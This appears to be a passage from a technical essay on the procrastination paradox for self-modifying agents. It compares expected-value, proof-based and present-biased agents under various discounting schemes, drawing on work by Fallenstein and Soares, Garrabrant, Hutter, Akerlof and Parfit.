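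How fast the agents learn depends on how much past success they have to outweigh. Let p be the probability that the next agent is 20 per cent better, and suppose that otherwise it is equally good. If the successor will act, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.2p), which is more than 1 only if p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Suppose also that the agents use the one-step rule and estimate p by Laplace's rule of succession. After s improvements and k steps without one, this rule gives

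p = (s + 1)/(s + k + 2).

If there were ten improvements before quality levelled off, p starts at 11/12. It is still 11/19, or 58 per cent, after seven steps without an improvement, and falls to 55 per cent after eight. The agent at that point stops waiting and acts. Its success is worth 0.43 when discounted back to the step where quality levelled off, so the agents have lost more than half the value by waiting.

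A longer record of success delays the correction. After a hundred improvements, an agent waits through 80 steps without another before it acts, and by then the success is worth only about 0.0002. The agents' confidence was reasonable given their record, but it led them to lose almost all of the success's value. An agent that is certain of the next improvement, with p fixed at 1, never corrects itself.

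An agent that knows quality has a ceiling can avoid the mistake without this delay. For example, if quality is the probability of success, it cannot exceed 1. Once it has levelled off at 0.95, the agent can act at once, however often its predecessors improved, because leaving the task to even a perfect successor would be worth only 0.9 after discounting.

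## Do expected-value and proof-based agents reach different verdicts about waiting?

An agent that demands proof before it waits can still share the optimism that keeps other agents waiting, because proofs can be about probabilities. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe proves that an action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback action. If the probabilities favour a gamble, the agent can prove the gamble is worth taking.

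Expected-value and proof-based agents differ in what they must establish about their successors. An expected-value maximiser relies on its estimate of the average gain, however it arrived at it, while a proof-based agent must derive the gain from its axioms. A proof-based agent may require proof of a gain on average or in every possible outcome, and these two standards can lead to opposite decisions.

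### Triple or nothing

Suppose that each self-modification either triples the agent's quality or destroys its ability to act, with equal chance. Let γ be 0.9 and the starting quality 1. Modifying once and then acting is worth

0.9 × (½ × 3 + ½ × 0) = 1.35.

Each further modification multiplies the expected present value by 1.35, so a plan to modify ten times and then act has an expected present value of about 20. The chance of still being able to act after ten modifications is 1 in 1,024. All of the plan's value comes from that case, in which the quality is 59,049 and the present value is about 20,600.

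An expected-value maximiser that compares acting now with making one more modification always chooses the modification, because it considers only the average and so treats the gamble like a guaranteed improvement ratio of 1.5. It survives n modifications with probability (½)^n, so it is certain to lose its ability to act eventually, on average at the second modification. It then gets 0, although it could have had 1 by acting at the start.

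An agent that requires proof of a higher expected value also accepts the first modification. Fallenstein and Soares's framework can represent the bad outcome. It assigns a probability and a fixed utility to the case where the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, so that the agent no longer chooses actions in the usual way. Here the probability is ½ and the utility is 0. Utilities in the framework can't exceed 1, but the agent can divide quality by ten and compare 0.135 with 0.1. If the successor is programmed to act at once, the proof is a short calculation.

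An agent that requires proof of improvement in every outcome rejects the modification, because one outcome would leave it with 0 instead of 1. It acts immediately and gets 1. But this standard is very restrictive. The agent would also reject a modification with a 0.999999 probability of tripling its quality.

With a discount, such an agent can't even wait for a better chance of success. In the earlier task that allows only one attempt, the probability of success rises from 0.60 to 0.90 at the next step. In any outcome where an attempt now would succeed, waiting yields a discounted payoff of at most 0.9 instead of 1. The agent therefore acts now and accepts a 40 per cent chance of failure.

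The table compares the three standards for γ = 0.9, assuming that the successor acts if it can.

| Prospect at the next step | Acting now | Waiting | Highest expected value | Proof of higher expected value | Proof of improvement in every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good successor | 1 | 0.9 | Act | Act | Act |
| Successor certain to be 20 per cent better | 1 | 1.08 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
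| Success probability rises from 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | Wait | Wait | Act |
| Triple or nothing | 1 | 1.35 | Modify | Modify | Act |

A successor that is free to modify itself again is harder to value. If every surviving agent proved that modifying was at least as good as acting, nobody would ever do the task, so modifying would be worth 0 and all of these proofs would have false conclusions. So if the agents' theories are sound, some agent in the line must choose to act, provided the line survives long enough. The same is true of expected-value maximisers whose predictions are correct.

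Soundness doesn't limit the risk the agents take before one of them acts. The first agent could accept a chain of programs written to modify themselves ten times and then do the task, because the plan's calculated value of 20 is correct. It would only have to show that the plan was at least as good as acting now, not that it was the best available.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must meet a stricter condition. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, starting a rewrite now must be worth more than continuing the proof search and producing any alternative rewrite later. In this gamble, a later plan with enough extra modifications is always worth more. If the condition covers every alternative the search could find, no plan meets it, so a machine with a sound theory would keep searching and never do the task.

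### When quality has no upper bound

With equal successors and a discount, the agents' theories only had to be consistent. That result depended on inequality (10), where the sum of the remaining weights d_t is the most an action can still earn, because utility at each step is at most 1.

Now let b_t be the upper limit on utility at step t. The remaining earnings after step m are then at most

Σ_(t>m) d_t × b_t.

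If this sum is finite and computable, (10) remains Π1 when the new sum replaces the old one. The sum can be finite even if quality grows without limit. For example, with γ = 0.8 and quality growing by 10 per cent a step, the terms shrink by 12 per cent a step.

With γ = 0.9 and 20 per cent growth, the terms grow by 8 per cent a step and the sum is infinite. The left side of (10) is then infinite for every action, including one after which nobody ever does the task. Inequality (10) is therefore always true and no longer distinguishes better actions from worse ones.

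The original comparison, (9), still makes sense but now takes a more complicated form. It means that for every step k and every margin ε > 0, there is a step m by which action a has earned at least as much as the fallback action earns by step k, minus ε. No single pair of numbers can refute this, because a larger m might still work.

With equal successors and γ = 0.9, 22 steps without a press refuted the claim that waiting was as good as pressing. With 20 per cent growth per step and the same discount, a success after 22 steps of waiting would be worth 5.4, so the agents seem to have more reason to wait than at the start. Because every later success is worth more than acting now, the claim that waiting is at least as good amounts to the claim that somebody will act eventually, which is the same kind of claim that misled the undiscounted agents.

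Fallenstein's chain of theories doesn't help here, because each theory proves the next one sound only for Π1 statements. The agents need theories that are at least 1-consistent, since a theory that is merely consistent may again prove that somebody will act when nobody does. A 1-consistent theory can't prove a false claim of the form "for every k there is an m", because it would then prove, for some particular k, that an m exists when none does.

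### Valuing a successor one cannot predict

All these calculations took the successor's quality as given. Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent can reason about a smarter successor only in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. They call such reasoning Vingean reflection. The Alignment Forum's article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves and could conclude that it would try to win.

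A proof-based agent may rely on its successor to do at least as well as the successor's fallback policy. This guarantees only a minimum, but with discounting, waiting is worthwhile only if the gain is large enough to offset the discount. Suppose γ is 0.9, the successor's fallback action has a quality of 1, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the successor will find a plan with a quality of 2. An expected-value maximiser values waiting at 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53 and waits. A proof-based agent that can prove only the minimum values waiting at 0.9 and acts.

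To justify waiting, the proof-based agent would have to prove that the successor's expected quality is above 1.11. It might do this if the improvement came from something it understood, such as a faster processor running a familiar procedure. A gain that depends on ideas the agent hasn't had yet is much harder to prove.

An automatic check of this kind also can't both always give an answer and always be right. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider programs that score 1 if they stop and output 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the present program scores 0, and a checker that always gives an answer decides whether a new program is better. The new program could run the checker on itself, then output 0 if the checker approves it and 1 if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. Letting the checker toss coins doesn't help, because if a random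 checker were right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs, a deterministic one could simulate every outcome of its coin tosses and always be right.

A checker that approves only changes it can prove are improvements can avoid false approvals if its theory is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. To approve a change, it has to prove that the current program scores 0, which may mean proving that the program runs forever. In some of these missed cases, the current program scores 0 and its successor would score 1, so waiting would be right for any discount factor.

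Tests with a time limit always produce a result, but they may measure the wrong thing. In one of Moser and colleagues' constructions, a program at first solves every task correctly, but too slowly for the test. Each change makes the program fast enough on one task and makes it fail another. With ten tasks, five changes raise the test score from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time falls from 10 to 5. An agent that estimated its improvement from these scores would keep concluding that it should wait, even as its successors got worse.

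*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard stricter than an estimate but weaker than a proof. Each change has to pass a statistical test, and the tests share a fixed error allowance. If the tests meet certain conditions, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. This limits mistaken approvals but doesn't protect the agent from bad luck. If the goal is expected discounted quality, triple or nothing would pass an accurate test every time, because it is an improvement by that measure.

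Expected-value maximisers have their own difficulty with smarter successors. Standard models assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that knew a deterministic successor's program and observations would therefore know what the successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the usual expected-utility framework doesn't capture Vingean reflection, in which an agent reasons about a smarter successor without being able to predict its exact actions. A more realistic maximiser needs to assign probabilities to facts that it could in principle compute but hasn't yet.

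### Trust in future probabilities

Christiano's probabilistic system is also vulnerable to the paradox, a result for which Fallenstein and Soares cite a 2014 paper by Fallenstein. The system assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Taylor notes that the proof for Christiano's system is similar to her own for reflective oracles but doesn't use recursion to define a later press.

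The ordinary rules of probability for logical statements don't prevent this kind of mistake. A system can assign probability 0 to a press at each particular step and still assign probability 1 to a press at some step. Any finite set of these assignments is consistent, just as any finite set of axioms was in the consistent but unsound theory of the button. With a discount and equal successors, such a system should value waiting at 0, because it expects no press within any given number of steps, and a press after enough steps is worth almost nothing. If present values grow, the discount no longer has this effect.

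*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program called a logical inductor, which updates its probabilities for mathematical statements every day. The program treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It comes to rely on its own later probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 95 per cent, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 95 per cent.

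There is a deliberate exception for statements such as "On that later day, the program will give this statement a probability below 50 per cent." If the program gives it 50 per cent or more, the statement is false, so the program shouldn't adopt its later opinion. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this by replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the result as self-trust with only limited-precision access to later beliefs.

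This kind of trust lets an agent value a smarter successor without predicting its choice. Suppose exactly one of two plans will work, and the agent gives each a 50 per cent chance. It expects its successor to have worked out which plan is right and to choose it. With γ = 0.9, waiting is therefore worth 0.9, while acting now is worth 0.5. The agent's average forecast for each plan is still 50 per cent, so it doesn't expect either plan to look better later.

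Logical inductors also avoid one of the errors behind the paradox. Suppose agents that don't discount the future used a logical inductor to estimate the probability of a later press, and each waited only if the estimate was 1. If they all waited, the inductor's probability of a press would be 1 in the limit. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's limiting probability is 1 only for statements that its underlying theory can prove. A 1-consistent theory can't prove that a press will come when none does, so the agents can't all wait forever.

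This argument sets no limit on how long they wait. The theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows, so the program can be completely wrong on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that you could ruin all of the program's beliefs on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor. An agent with a discount can press at step 0 even if its estimates are poor, as long as it knows that its successors are no better.

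When successors improve, the discount leaves a margin for error. If waiting is worth 1.08 and acting is worth 1, the agent chooses correctly once its estimates are off by less than 0.08. But the theorems about expectations apply only to quantities between 0 and 1, so they don't cover quality that grows without limit.

Other researchers have weakened self-trust while still using logic. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver suggests letting an agent act when it proves that a statement is "assertible", meaning that the statement has a perfect rational justification. His system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule that assertible statements are true. If the arithmetic it builds on is sound, it never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Weaver doesn't discuss the button, but it follows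 that if agents using his system all wait, the reason can't be that each has proved a later press to be assertible.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead drops the assumption that agents always know what they know, which blocks the usual derivation of Löb's theorem. But avoiding Löb's theorem isn't enough to avoid procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares note that versions of the button argument had already exposed problems in two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle.

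### Successors that make mistakes

An online proposal considers agents that are rational only to a degree. Each takes action a with a probability proportional to

p(a) × e^(α × E[U | a]),

where p(a) is a starting weight for the action, E[U | a] is its expected utility, and α measures how rational the agent is. An agent with a higher α is more likely to choose the better action, so it may make sense to leave a decision to a successor with a higher α. The proposer argued that this also avoids procrastination. A successor always has some chance of not pressing the button, so at some point it should be worth pressing now.

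Without a discount, this argument fails if the chance of error is constant. If every successor tries to press but fails 10 per cent of the time, without damaging the button, the chance of a press is 90 per cent after one successor, 99 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after three. The chance approaches 100 per cent, so an agent loses no expected value by leaving the button to an endless line of successors. The same is true if the successors all intend to wait but each has a fixed chance of pressing by accident.

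The proposed formula gives the same result. Pressing now is worth 1, and since every agent has some chance of pressing, waiting is also worth 1. If the two actions have equal starting weights, each agent presses with probability ½, whatever its α, so a more rational successor is no more likely to press. Some agent is certain to press eventually, but only because the agents choose at random between tied actions.

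An agent can lose by waiting if its successors' errors become rarer. Suppose the successors intend to wait, and their chances of pressing by accident are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The chance that any of them ever presses is then only about 42 per cent, so an agent that knows this should press now. If the chance of an accidental press stayed constant instead, some successor would eventually press with probability 1, and the agent would lose nothing by waiting.

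A discount breaks the tie between pressing now and waiting, so more rational agents press more often. With γ = 0.9 and equal starting weights, an agent with α = 10 presses about 78 per cent of the time at each step, and one with α = 100 more than 99.99 per cent. A discount also removes almost all the value of waiting for a successor to press by mistake. If each successor has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so, waiting for the mistake is worth 1 without a discount but only about 0.00001 with γ = 0.99.

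If the successor is better, the effect of errors depends on whether it can try again after failing. Suppose γ is 0.9 and all later agents are 20 per cent better than the present one. If a failed attempt does no harm, waiting is still worthwhile as long as each later agent fails less than 44 per cent of the time. If a failure ends the task, the limit drops to 7.4 per cent.

Suppose expected present values grow without limit, and an agent always intends to take another triple-or-nothing gamble but has a 1 per cent chance at each step of doing the task by mistake. Its expected value is infinite, because the 1.35-fold growth in expected present value at each step outweighs the 1 per cent chance of stopping. But it has a 98 per cent chance of losing its ability to act before it makes that mistake, in which case it gets nothing.

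## Does it matter what kind of discounting the agent uses?

So far, discounting has meant multiplying value by the same factor γ for each step of delay, which economists call exponential or geometric discounting. Under some other kinds of discounting, a line of agents can wait forever even though the successors are no better.

### Costs now, benefits later

Pressing the button takes no effort, but most tasks take effort now and bring their benefit later. Suppose the agent that does the task spends effort c immediately, and a benefit b arrives one step later. For an exponential discounter, doing the task is worth γb − c when the agent acts, and each step of delay multiplies this value by γ. If the value is positive, the agent should act at once. If it is negative, the agent doesn't want to act now or plan to act later.

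A present-biased agent also multiplies all future value by an extra factor β below 1. With c = 6, b = 8, β = 0.5, and γ = 1 to isolate the bias, acting now is worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2. Acting tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1, because the bias then shrinks the cost as well as the benefit. The agent therefore prefers to act tomorrow, and when tomorrow comes, it prefers the day after. Adding an ordinary discount of γ = 0.99 changes the two values only slightly, to −2.04 and 0.95.

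The economist George Akerlof described this kind of delay in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), with a story about a package he kept meaning to send. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* gives a simplified version in which each day of delay costs 1 unit. Suppose sending the package costs 20 units of effort, and costs on the present day seem 10 per cent larger than they are. Sending it today then seems to cost 22, while sending it tomorrow seems to cost 20 plus 1 for the delay. Akerlof therefore waits, and he makes the same comparison every morning. After a hundred days of delay he has lost 100 units, five times the effort he was avoiding.

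Every day of delay does real harm in this story, as it does with the discounted button. But the bias makes sending the package today seem 2 units worse than it is, while a day's delay does only 1 unit of harm.

### Agents that foresee their own bias

Akerlof waits because he expects to send the package tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) distinguishes naive people like him, who don't foresee their later bias, from sophisticated people, who do. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when a task is unpleasant now and rewarded later, a small bias can severely harm naive people but not sophisticated ones.

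Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrates the difference with a term paper that a student must finish in one of four periods. The effort required is 3 in the first period, then 5, 8 and 13, and the reward is always the same. An unbiased student writes the paper immediately. A naive student with β = 0.5 keeps preferring to wait until the next period, and so writes it in the last one, at an effort of 13. A sophisticated student with the same β writes it in the second period, knowing that it would otherwise wait until the last, because the student discounts that later effort of 13 to 6.5, which is still more than 5.

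The sophisticated student reasons backwards from the deadline, but an endless line of agents has no deadline. In the example with a cost of 6, every agent values acting at −2, and waiting is never worth less than 0. So no agent acts, not even a sophisticated one that correctly predicts that later agents won't act either.

Foresight helps more if acting now is better than never acting. Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, studies a single task of this kind, with no deadline and known costs and benefits. In his example, the cost is 1, the benefit is 5, γ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Acting now is worth 1, acting at the next step is worth 1.2, and acting the step after that is worth 0.96. Each agent therefore prefers to delay by exactly one step.

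Sophisticated agents can't all be certain to act, because each would then leave the task to the next. In Asheim's solution, each acts with probability ½. Waiting is then worth 1, the same as acting, and the average delay is one step.

Partly naive agents take longer to act. Asheim's partly naive agent believes that with probability p its present preferences will persist at the next step, so that it will carry out its plan to act then. In the example, his formula reduces to (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½, where q is the probability that an agent acts at each step. When p is 0.25, q is one-third and the average delay is two steps; when p is 0.4, q is one-sixth and the average delay is five steps. Once p reaches ½, the agent never acts. Asheim notes that the agent can keep believing in any p below 1 whatever happens, since it can attribute each change of preference to bad luck.

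In O'Donoghue and Rabin's later model, a partly naive agent underestimates how strong its bias will be. If the agent in Asheim's example expects a future β of 0.6 instead of 0.5, it predicts that each successor will act with probability 7/8. Waiting then seems worth 1.17, so it waits, and so does every successor. According to Asheim, any underestimate, however small, has this effect if the agent expects its successors to act with the same probability at every step.

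Even agents that know their bias exactly can wait forever if their beliefs about one another are inconsistent. In Asheim's example, an arrangement in which agents at even steps act and those at odd steps wait would be stable, and so would the reverse. Sarver points out that if the agents at even steps believe in one arrangement and those at odd steps believe in the other, each can expect its immediate successor to act, and then nobody acts. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this case by requiring beliefs about later steps to stay the same over time. An exponential discounter with equal successors doesn't need this requirement, because acting now is best whatever it believes about them.

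A self-modifying agent may be able to avoid procrastinating in a way that Akerlof couldn't. Asheim finds that his agent, unless completely naive, would accept a free device that committed it to acting at the next step. A program could commit itself this way by writing a successor that is certain to act and can't rewrite itself first. In the example with a cost of 6, this would be worth 1 to the present agent, compared with 0 if the task is never done.

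### Later agents that overturn the plan

Present bias causes these problems because the agents disagree about when to act. Callender explains the disagreement in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* with a choice between $100 and $110 a week later. Someone who halves the value of anything at least a week away, however long the delay, takes the $100 if it is available now. If both payments are a week further off, the same person prefers the $110, but switches to the $100 once the week has passed.

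In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only way to avoid such reversals if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends his result to weights that may change as the agent ages. It proves that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it uses at each later step are proportional to its original ones. An agent can meet this condition without a constant γ by attaching a fixed weight to each date.

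In Lattimore and Hutter's example of an agent that violates the condition, the agent cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. Acting yields 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, so the agent always prefers to wait one more step and never acts. The tail of its discounting vanishes almost immediately, but the two-step window moves forward with the agent. If the agent instead stopped caring after a fixed date, it would act by that date. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 acts at the third step.

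If its successors are equally good, the agent with the two-step window faces the original tie, and it and all its successors may wait forever. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have such a window. Lattimore and Hutter say serious trouble seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward delay this way.

Small departures from consistent discounting aren't always dangerous. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by adding up the changes in the discount weights from one step to the next, so rounding errors in a geometric discount do little harm. Akerlof's bias was also small, but it recurred every day, so its effects could add up.

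Callender argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational, and that its association with bad outcomes doesn't show that it is irrational. The examples of waiting agents don't settle that dispute. In Asheim's example, every agent would rather act now than have the task never done, so endless waiting is worse by every agent's standards. In the example with a cost of 6, each agent would rather leave the task undone than do it itself, and the agents want different things.

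### Weights that fall slowly

Agents that agree about when to act may still wait forever if the weights they give to future dates fall too slowly and their successors improve. Fallenstein and Soares started from the framework in Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which allows such weights. It requires the weights on all dates to add up to 1 but sets no condition on how fast they fall.

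If the steps are numbered from 1 and step t has weight 1/t², the weights sum to about 1.64. Dividing every weight by that number makes them sum to 1 without changing any choice. With equally good successors, the agent acts at step 1, because a success at step 2 is worth only a quarter as much. But the fraction lost by delaying one more step keeps shrinking, from 75 per cent at step 1 to 17 per cent at step 10 and 2 per cent at step 100.

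If each successor is better by a ratio g, waiting one more step pays when

g > (1 + 1/t)².

This holds from step 201 onwards if the improvement is 1 per cent per step, and from step 2,001 onwards if it is 0.1 per cent. Any steady improvement eventually outweighs the discounting from these weights, whereas a 1 per cent improvement never outweighs the discounting from a constant γ below 0.99.

The agent at step 1 would act if it looked only one step ahead. If it compares all the steps, it finds no best time to act, because the value of acting, as seen from step 1, eventually grows without limit. That value first falls from 1 to about 0.0002 around step 200, then rises and passes 1 at step 1,467.

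Even slower growth can cause trouble. If the quality at step t is t², the weights cancel it exactly, which restores the original tie. A constant discount factor γ would eventually outweigh this growth, as it did for the button that yields t units at time t.

### Growing horizons

In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) recommends weights that fall at about this rate. He describes them by their effective horizon, which is roughly the number of upcoming steps that carry half of the agent's remaining weight. With a constant γ of 0.95, the horizon is always 14 steps. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), which are close to 1/t² and add up to 1, the horizon at step t is t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

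Hutter favors a growing horizon because every fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A growing horizon also avoids an arbitrary choice of time scale. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the theoretical agent AIXI, calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in that model.

Hutter also remarks that "immortal agents are lazy", but his example concerns agents that don't discount, so it doesn't show that a growing horizon makes discounting agents postpone rewards forever. In the example, the agent can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k by switching to a new action at step k. If it lives for m steps and wants the highest average reward, it switches at step m. As m grows without limit, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never switches.

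With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the same agent switches at step 2, where the weighted reward is 0.083, compared with 0 at step 1 and 0.056 at step 3. A growing horizon therefore causes endless waiting only if the reward also grows faster than the weights fall, and here the reward levels off too soon.

The weights 1/(t(t+1)) meet the conditions for inequality (10), Fallenstein and Soares's finite test for discounted goals, so with equally good successors a consistent theory still can't prove that waiting forever is as good as pressing. But refuting this claim takes more steps without a press as the agent gets older, which is a further difficulty for proof-based agents.

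| Weights | Step | Value lost by one more step of delay | Effective horizon | Steps without a press that refute waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | Any | 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1 | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 10 | 17% | 10 | 101 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 100 | 2.0% | 100 | 10,001 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1,000 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 1,000,001 |

The last column follows from the fact that the weights from step t onwards sum to 1/t. Pressing at step t is worth 1/(t(t+1)), so the claim fails only once the unused weight falls below that, which takes t² + 1 steps from step t.

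### What the discount has to do

If successors are no better and acting has no immediate cost, giving its own step more weight than any later one is enough to keep each agent from procrastinating. If acting has an immediate cost or successors improve, it also matters that the agents agree, because a plan to act later is useful only if the later agent will keep to it. Attaching weights to fixed dates or using a constant discount factor γ ensures that they agree.

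If quality has an upper bound, consistent weights with a finite sum are enough to end the waiting, however slowly they fall, because the total weight of the remaining steps shrinks toward zero. If quality improves steadily without a bound, the weights must keep falling fast enough to end it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls an effective horizon bounded if, for any chosen share of the remaining weight, some fixed number of steps covers all but that share from any starting point. Geometric discounting has this property, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that weights decaying faster than a geometric sequence also have it.

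Suppose at least half of the remaining weight always lies within the next h steps. That weight then at least halves every h steps, so if quality takes longer than h steps to double, the value of a late success shrinks to zero and some agent acts. With γ = 0.9, the weights halve about every 6.6 steps, while quality growing at 1 per cent per step takes about 70 steps to double. With weights of 1/t², the weight at step 100 takes about 41 steps to halve, but the weight at step 1,000 takes about 414, so by then quality growing at 1 per cent rises much faster than the weights fall.

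## Does discounting repair the reasoning or change the goal?

All these weights, whether they fall quickly or slowly, make an agent care when the task gets done. The agent in the original paradox only wants somebody to press the button at some time. That goal is coherent, because it ranks every outcome and the ranking has no loops. The agent's mistake is to believe that a press will come. A discounting agent presses because it wants an early press, and it can still hold the same belief about its successors. So one can object that discounting replaces the goal without correcting the faulty inference.

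The new goal also changes decisions where the reasoning was already sound. Suppose a device allows only one attempt. It works with probability 0.95 now, and it will certainly work after a repair that takes ten steps. An agent that doesn't care about timing should wait for the repair. With γ = 0.99, certain success in ten steps is worth 0.904, so the agent acts now and accepts a 5 per cent chance of failing for good. With γ = 0.999, it is worth 0.990, so the agent waits. A factor close to 1 does little harm over short delays but can still do a lot over long ones. Even with γ = 0.999, the agent prefers a 1 per cent chance of success now to certain success at step 4,603.

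Taylor had a similar doubt about the continuous utility functions that she thought might solve the problem. She asked whether a wonderful human civilisation that lasted some finite number of steps and then died could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. If the utility function is continuous, the answer must be yes. If every year is equally good and the yearly discount factor is 0.99, the first 459 years contain 99 per cent of the value of an everlasting civilisation. An agent with this discount would accept extinction after 459 years if that made the years before it just over 1 per cent better. Anyone who finds that absurd has a goal that isn't continuous, and would have to give it up to adopt the discount.

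### Is a later good worth less?

Pure time preference means valuing welfare less only because it comes later. In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination, although he used a discount in part of the paper. The economist W. S. Jevons had already separated the uncertainty of a future pleasure from its distance in time as reasons for giving it less weight. As Callender recounts, Jevons thought that "a being of perfect good sense and foresight" would allow for the uncertainty and ignore the distance.

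Derek Parfit made the same distinction in the 1980s. He argued that predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, but that this doesn't show that the correct ones matter less. His example was deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts as much as a billion deaths about 425 years later.

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen reports that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate of pure time preference. He suggests that they may have overlooked agent-relative reasons, which depend on a person's own relation to those affected, such as parents' special reasons to help their own children. Parfit had objected that such reasons wouldn't justify discounting grave harms, and that they would support a rate that declines over time. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing. But even if he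 is right, his defence of discounting is hard to apply to the button, because although an agent might have a special tie to its next version, its goal is for the button to be pressed, no matter who presses it.

Parfit thought that people could reasonably care less about their distant future because they will share fewer memories and traits with the person they will be then. Memories fade faster than character, so this reason produces a discount rate that falls with delay. Suppose memories and traits count equally, and a person loses half of the remaining memories and a fifth of the remaining traits each day. Delaying a benefit from day 1 to day 2 then multiplies its value by 0.68, and delaying it from day 2 to day 3 multiplies it by 0.72. Someone who restarts this discount from the present each day will overturn their own plans, as Strotz's result predicts.

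Kenneth Arrow's case for discounting was closer to the problem of endless waiting. He argued that without a discount, each generation would have to sacrifice too much for later ones. If countless generations lie ahead and savings grow, saving nearly always does more good than spending, and the same will be true for the next generation. He also argued that refusing to discount leads to a logical inconsistency.

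Pure time preference also discounts by clock time, so it doesn't limit the number of steps, which is what the paradox depends on. Arntzenius and colleagues have Eve make her infinitely many choices about the apple faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. Suppose the agents at the button likewise act at 12:00, 12:30, 12:45 and so on, and value falls by 10 per cent an hour. A press of quality 1 is then worth more than 0.9 at any step, so the value of later presses doesn't shrink to zero. If the successors are no better, the first agent still presses, because every delay loses a little value. But if quality rises steadily from 1 at 12:00 towards 1.2 at 1:00, the present value climbs towards 1.08 without reaching it, and waiting always looks better even though quality is bounded. To prevent this, the agents would need a discount for each handover. It is hard to think of a moral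 reason for such a discount, since it would make a press at 12:59 worth less just because more agents had passed up the chance.

### When the discount is a risk

A discount needn't express a preference about time at all. Suppose the agent wants only that somebody presses at some time, but the button may break for good. Let s be the probability that a working button is still working one step later, and suppose the risks at different steps are independent. A plan to press at step n succeeds only if the button lasts n steps, so its expected utility is

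s × s × … × s × 1 = s^n.

This expected utility, s^n, is also the present value of a press at step n with a discount factor γ = s. If the quality of a press varies by step, it becomes s^n × q_n. An agent that reaches step n and finds the button working knows that the earlier risks have passed, so it again values a press now at 1 and a press at the next step at s. All the consequences of a constant discount factor therefore apply here too, even though a press has a utility of 1 at every step.

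Economists use this kind of discount when they allow for the chance that humanity dies out, as the Stern Review on climate change did. Parfit called such a rate probabilistic and distinguished it from a discount for time itself. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives a yearly factor of 0.999, which leaves about 90 per cent of the original weight after a century.

The two kinds of discount can lead to different behavior if the agent learns that the button can't break. An agent with a pure time preference still presses at once, but for an agent that was worried only about losing its chance, s is now 1 and the original tie returns. So risk makes the agent press only while the risk lasts, and an agent that could fully protect its button could procrastinate again.

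The risk also has to be real. If a designer tells an agent that s is 0.99 when it is actually 0.999999, the agent keeps its goal but has a false belief, and it makes the same mistake about the ten-step repair as before. With the true figure, waiting for the repair is worth 0.99999, so the agent waits, as its goal requires.

A risk favors pressing the button early only if it threatens the chance to press later. Suppose pressing the button lights a lamp, the agent cares only about whether the lamp is burning in the distant future, and a fire would destroy the lamp whether or not it was lit. Pressing early doesn't protect the lamp from the fire, so the risk doesn't break the tie between pressing now and pressing later.

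A risk of breakdown that shrinks at each step protects less well against endless delay than a constant one. If the risk is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the chance that the button still works falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.656 and 0.615, but never below about 0.578. Every delay lowers that chance, so an agent whose successors would do the task equally well presses the button. If each successor would do the task better than the last, the agents could wait forever, even if none of them did it twice as well as the first.

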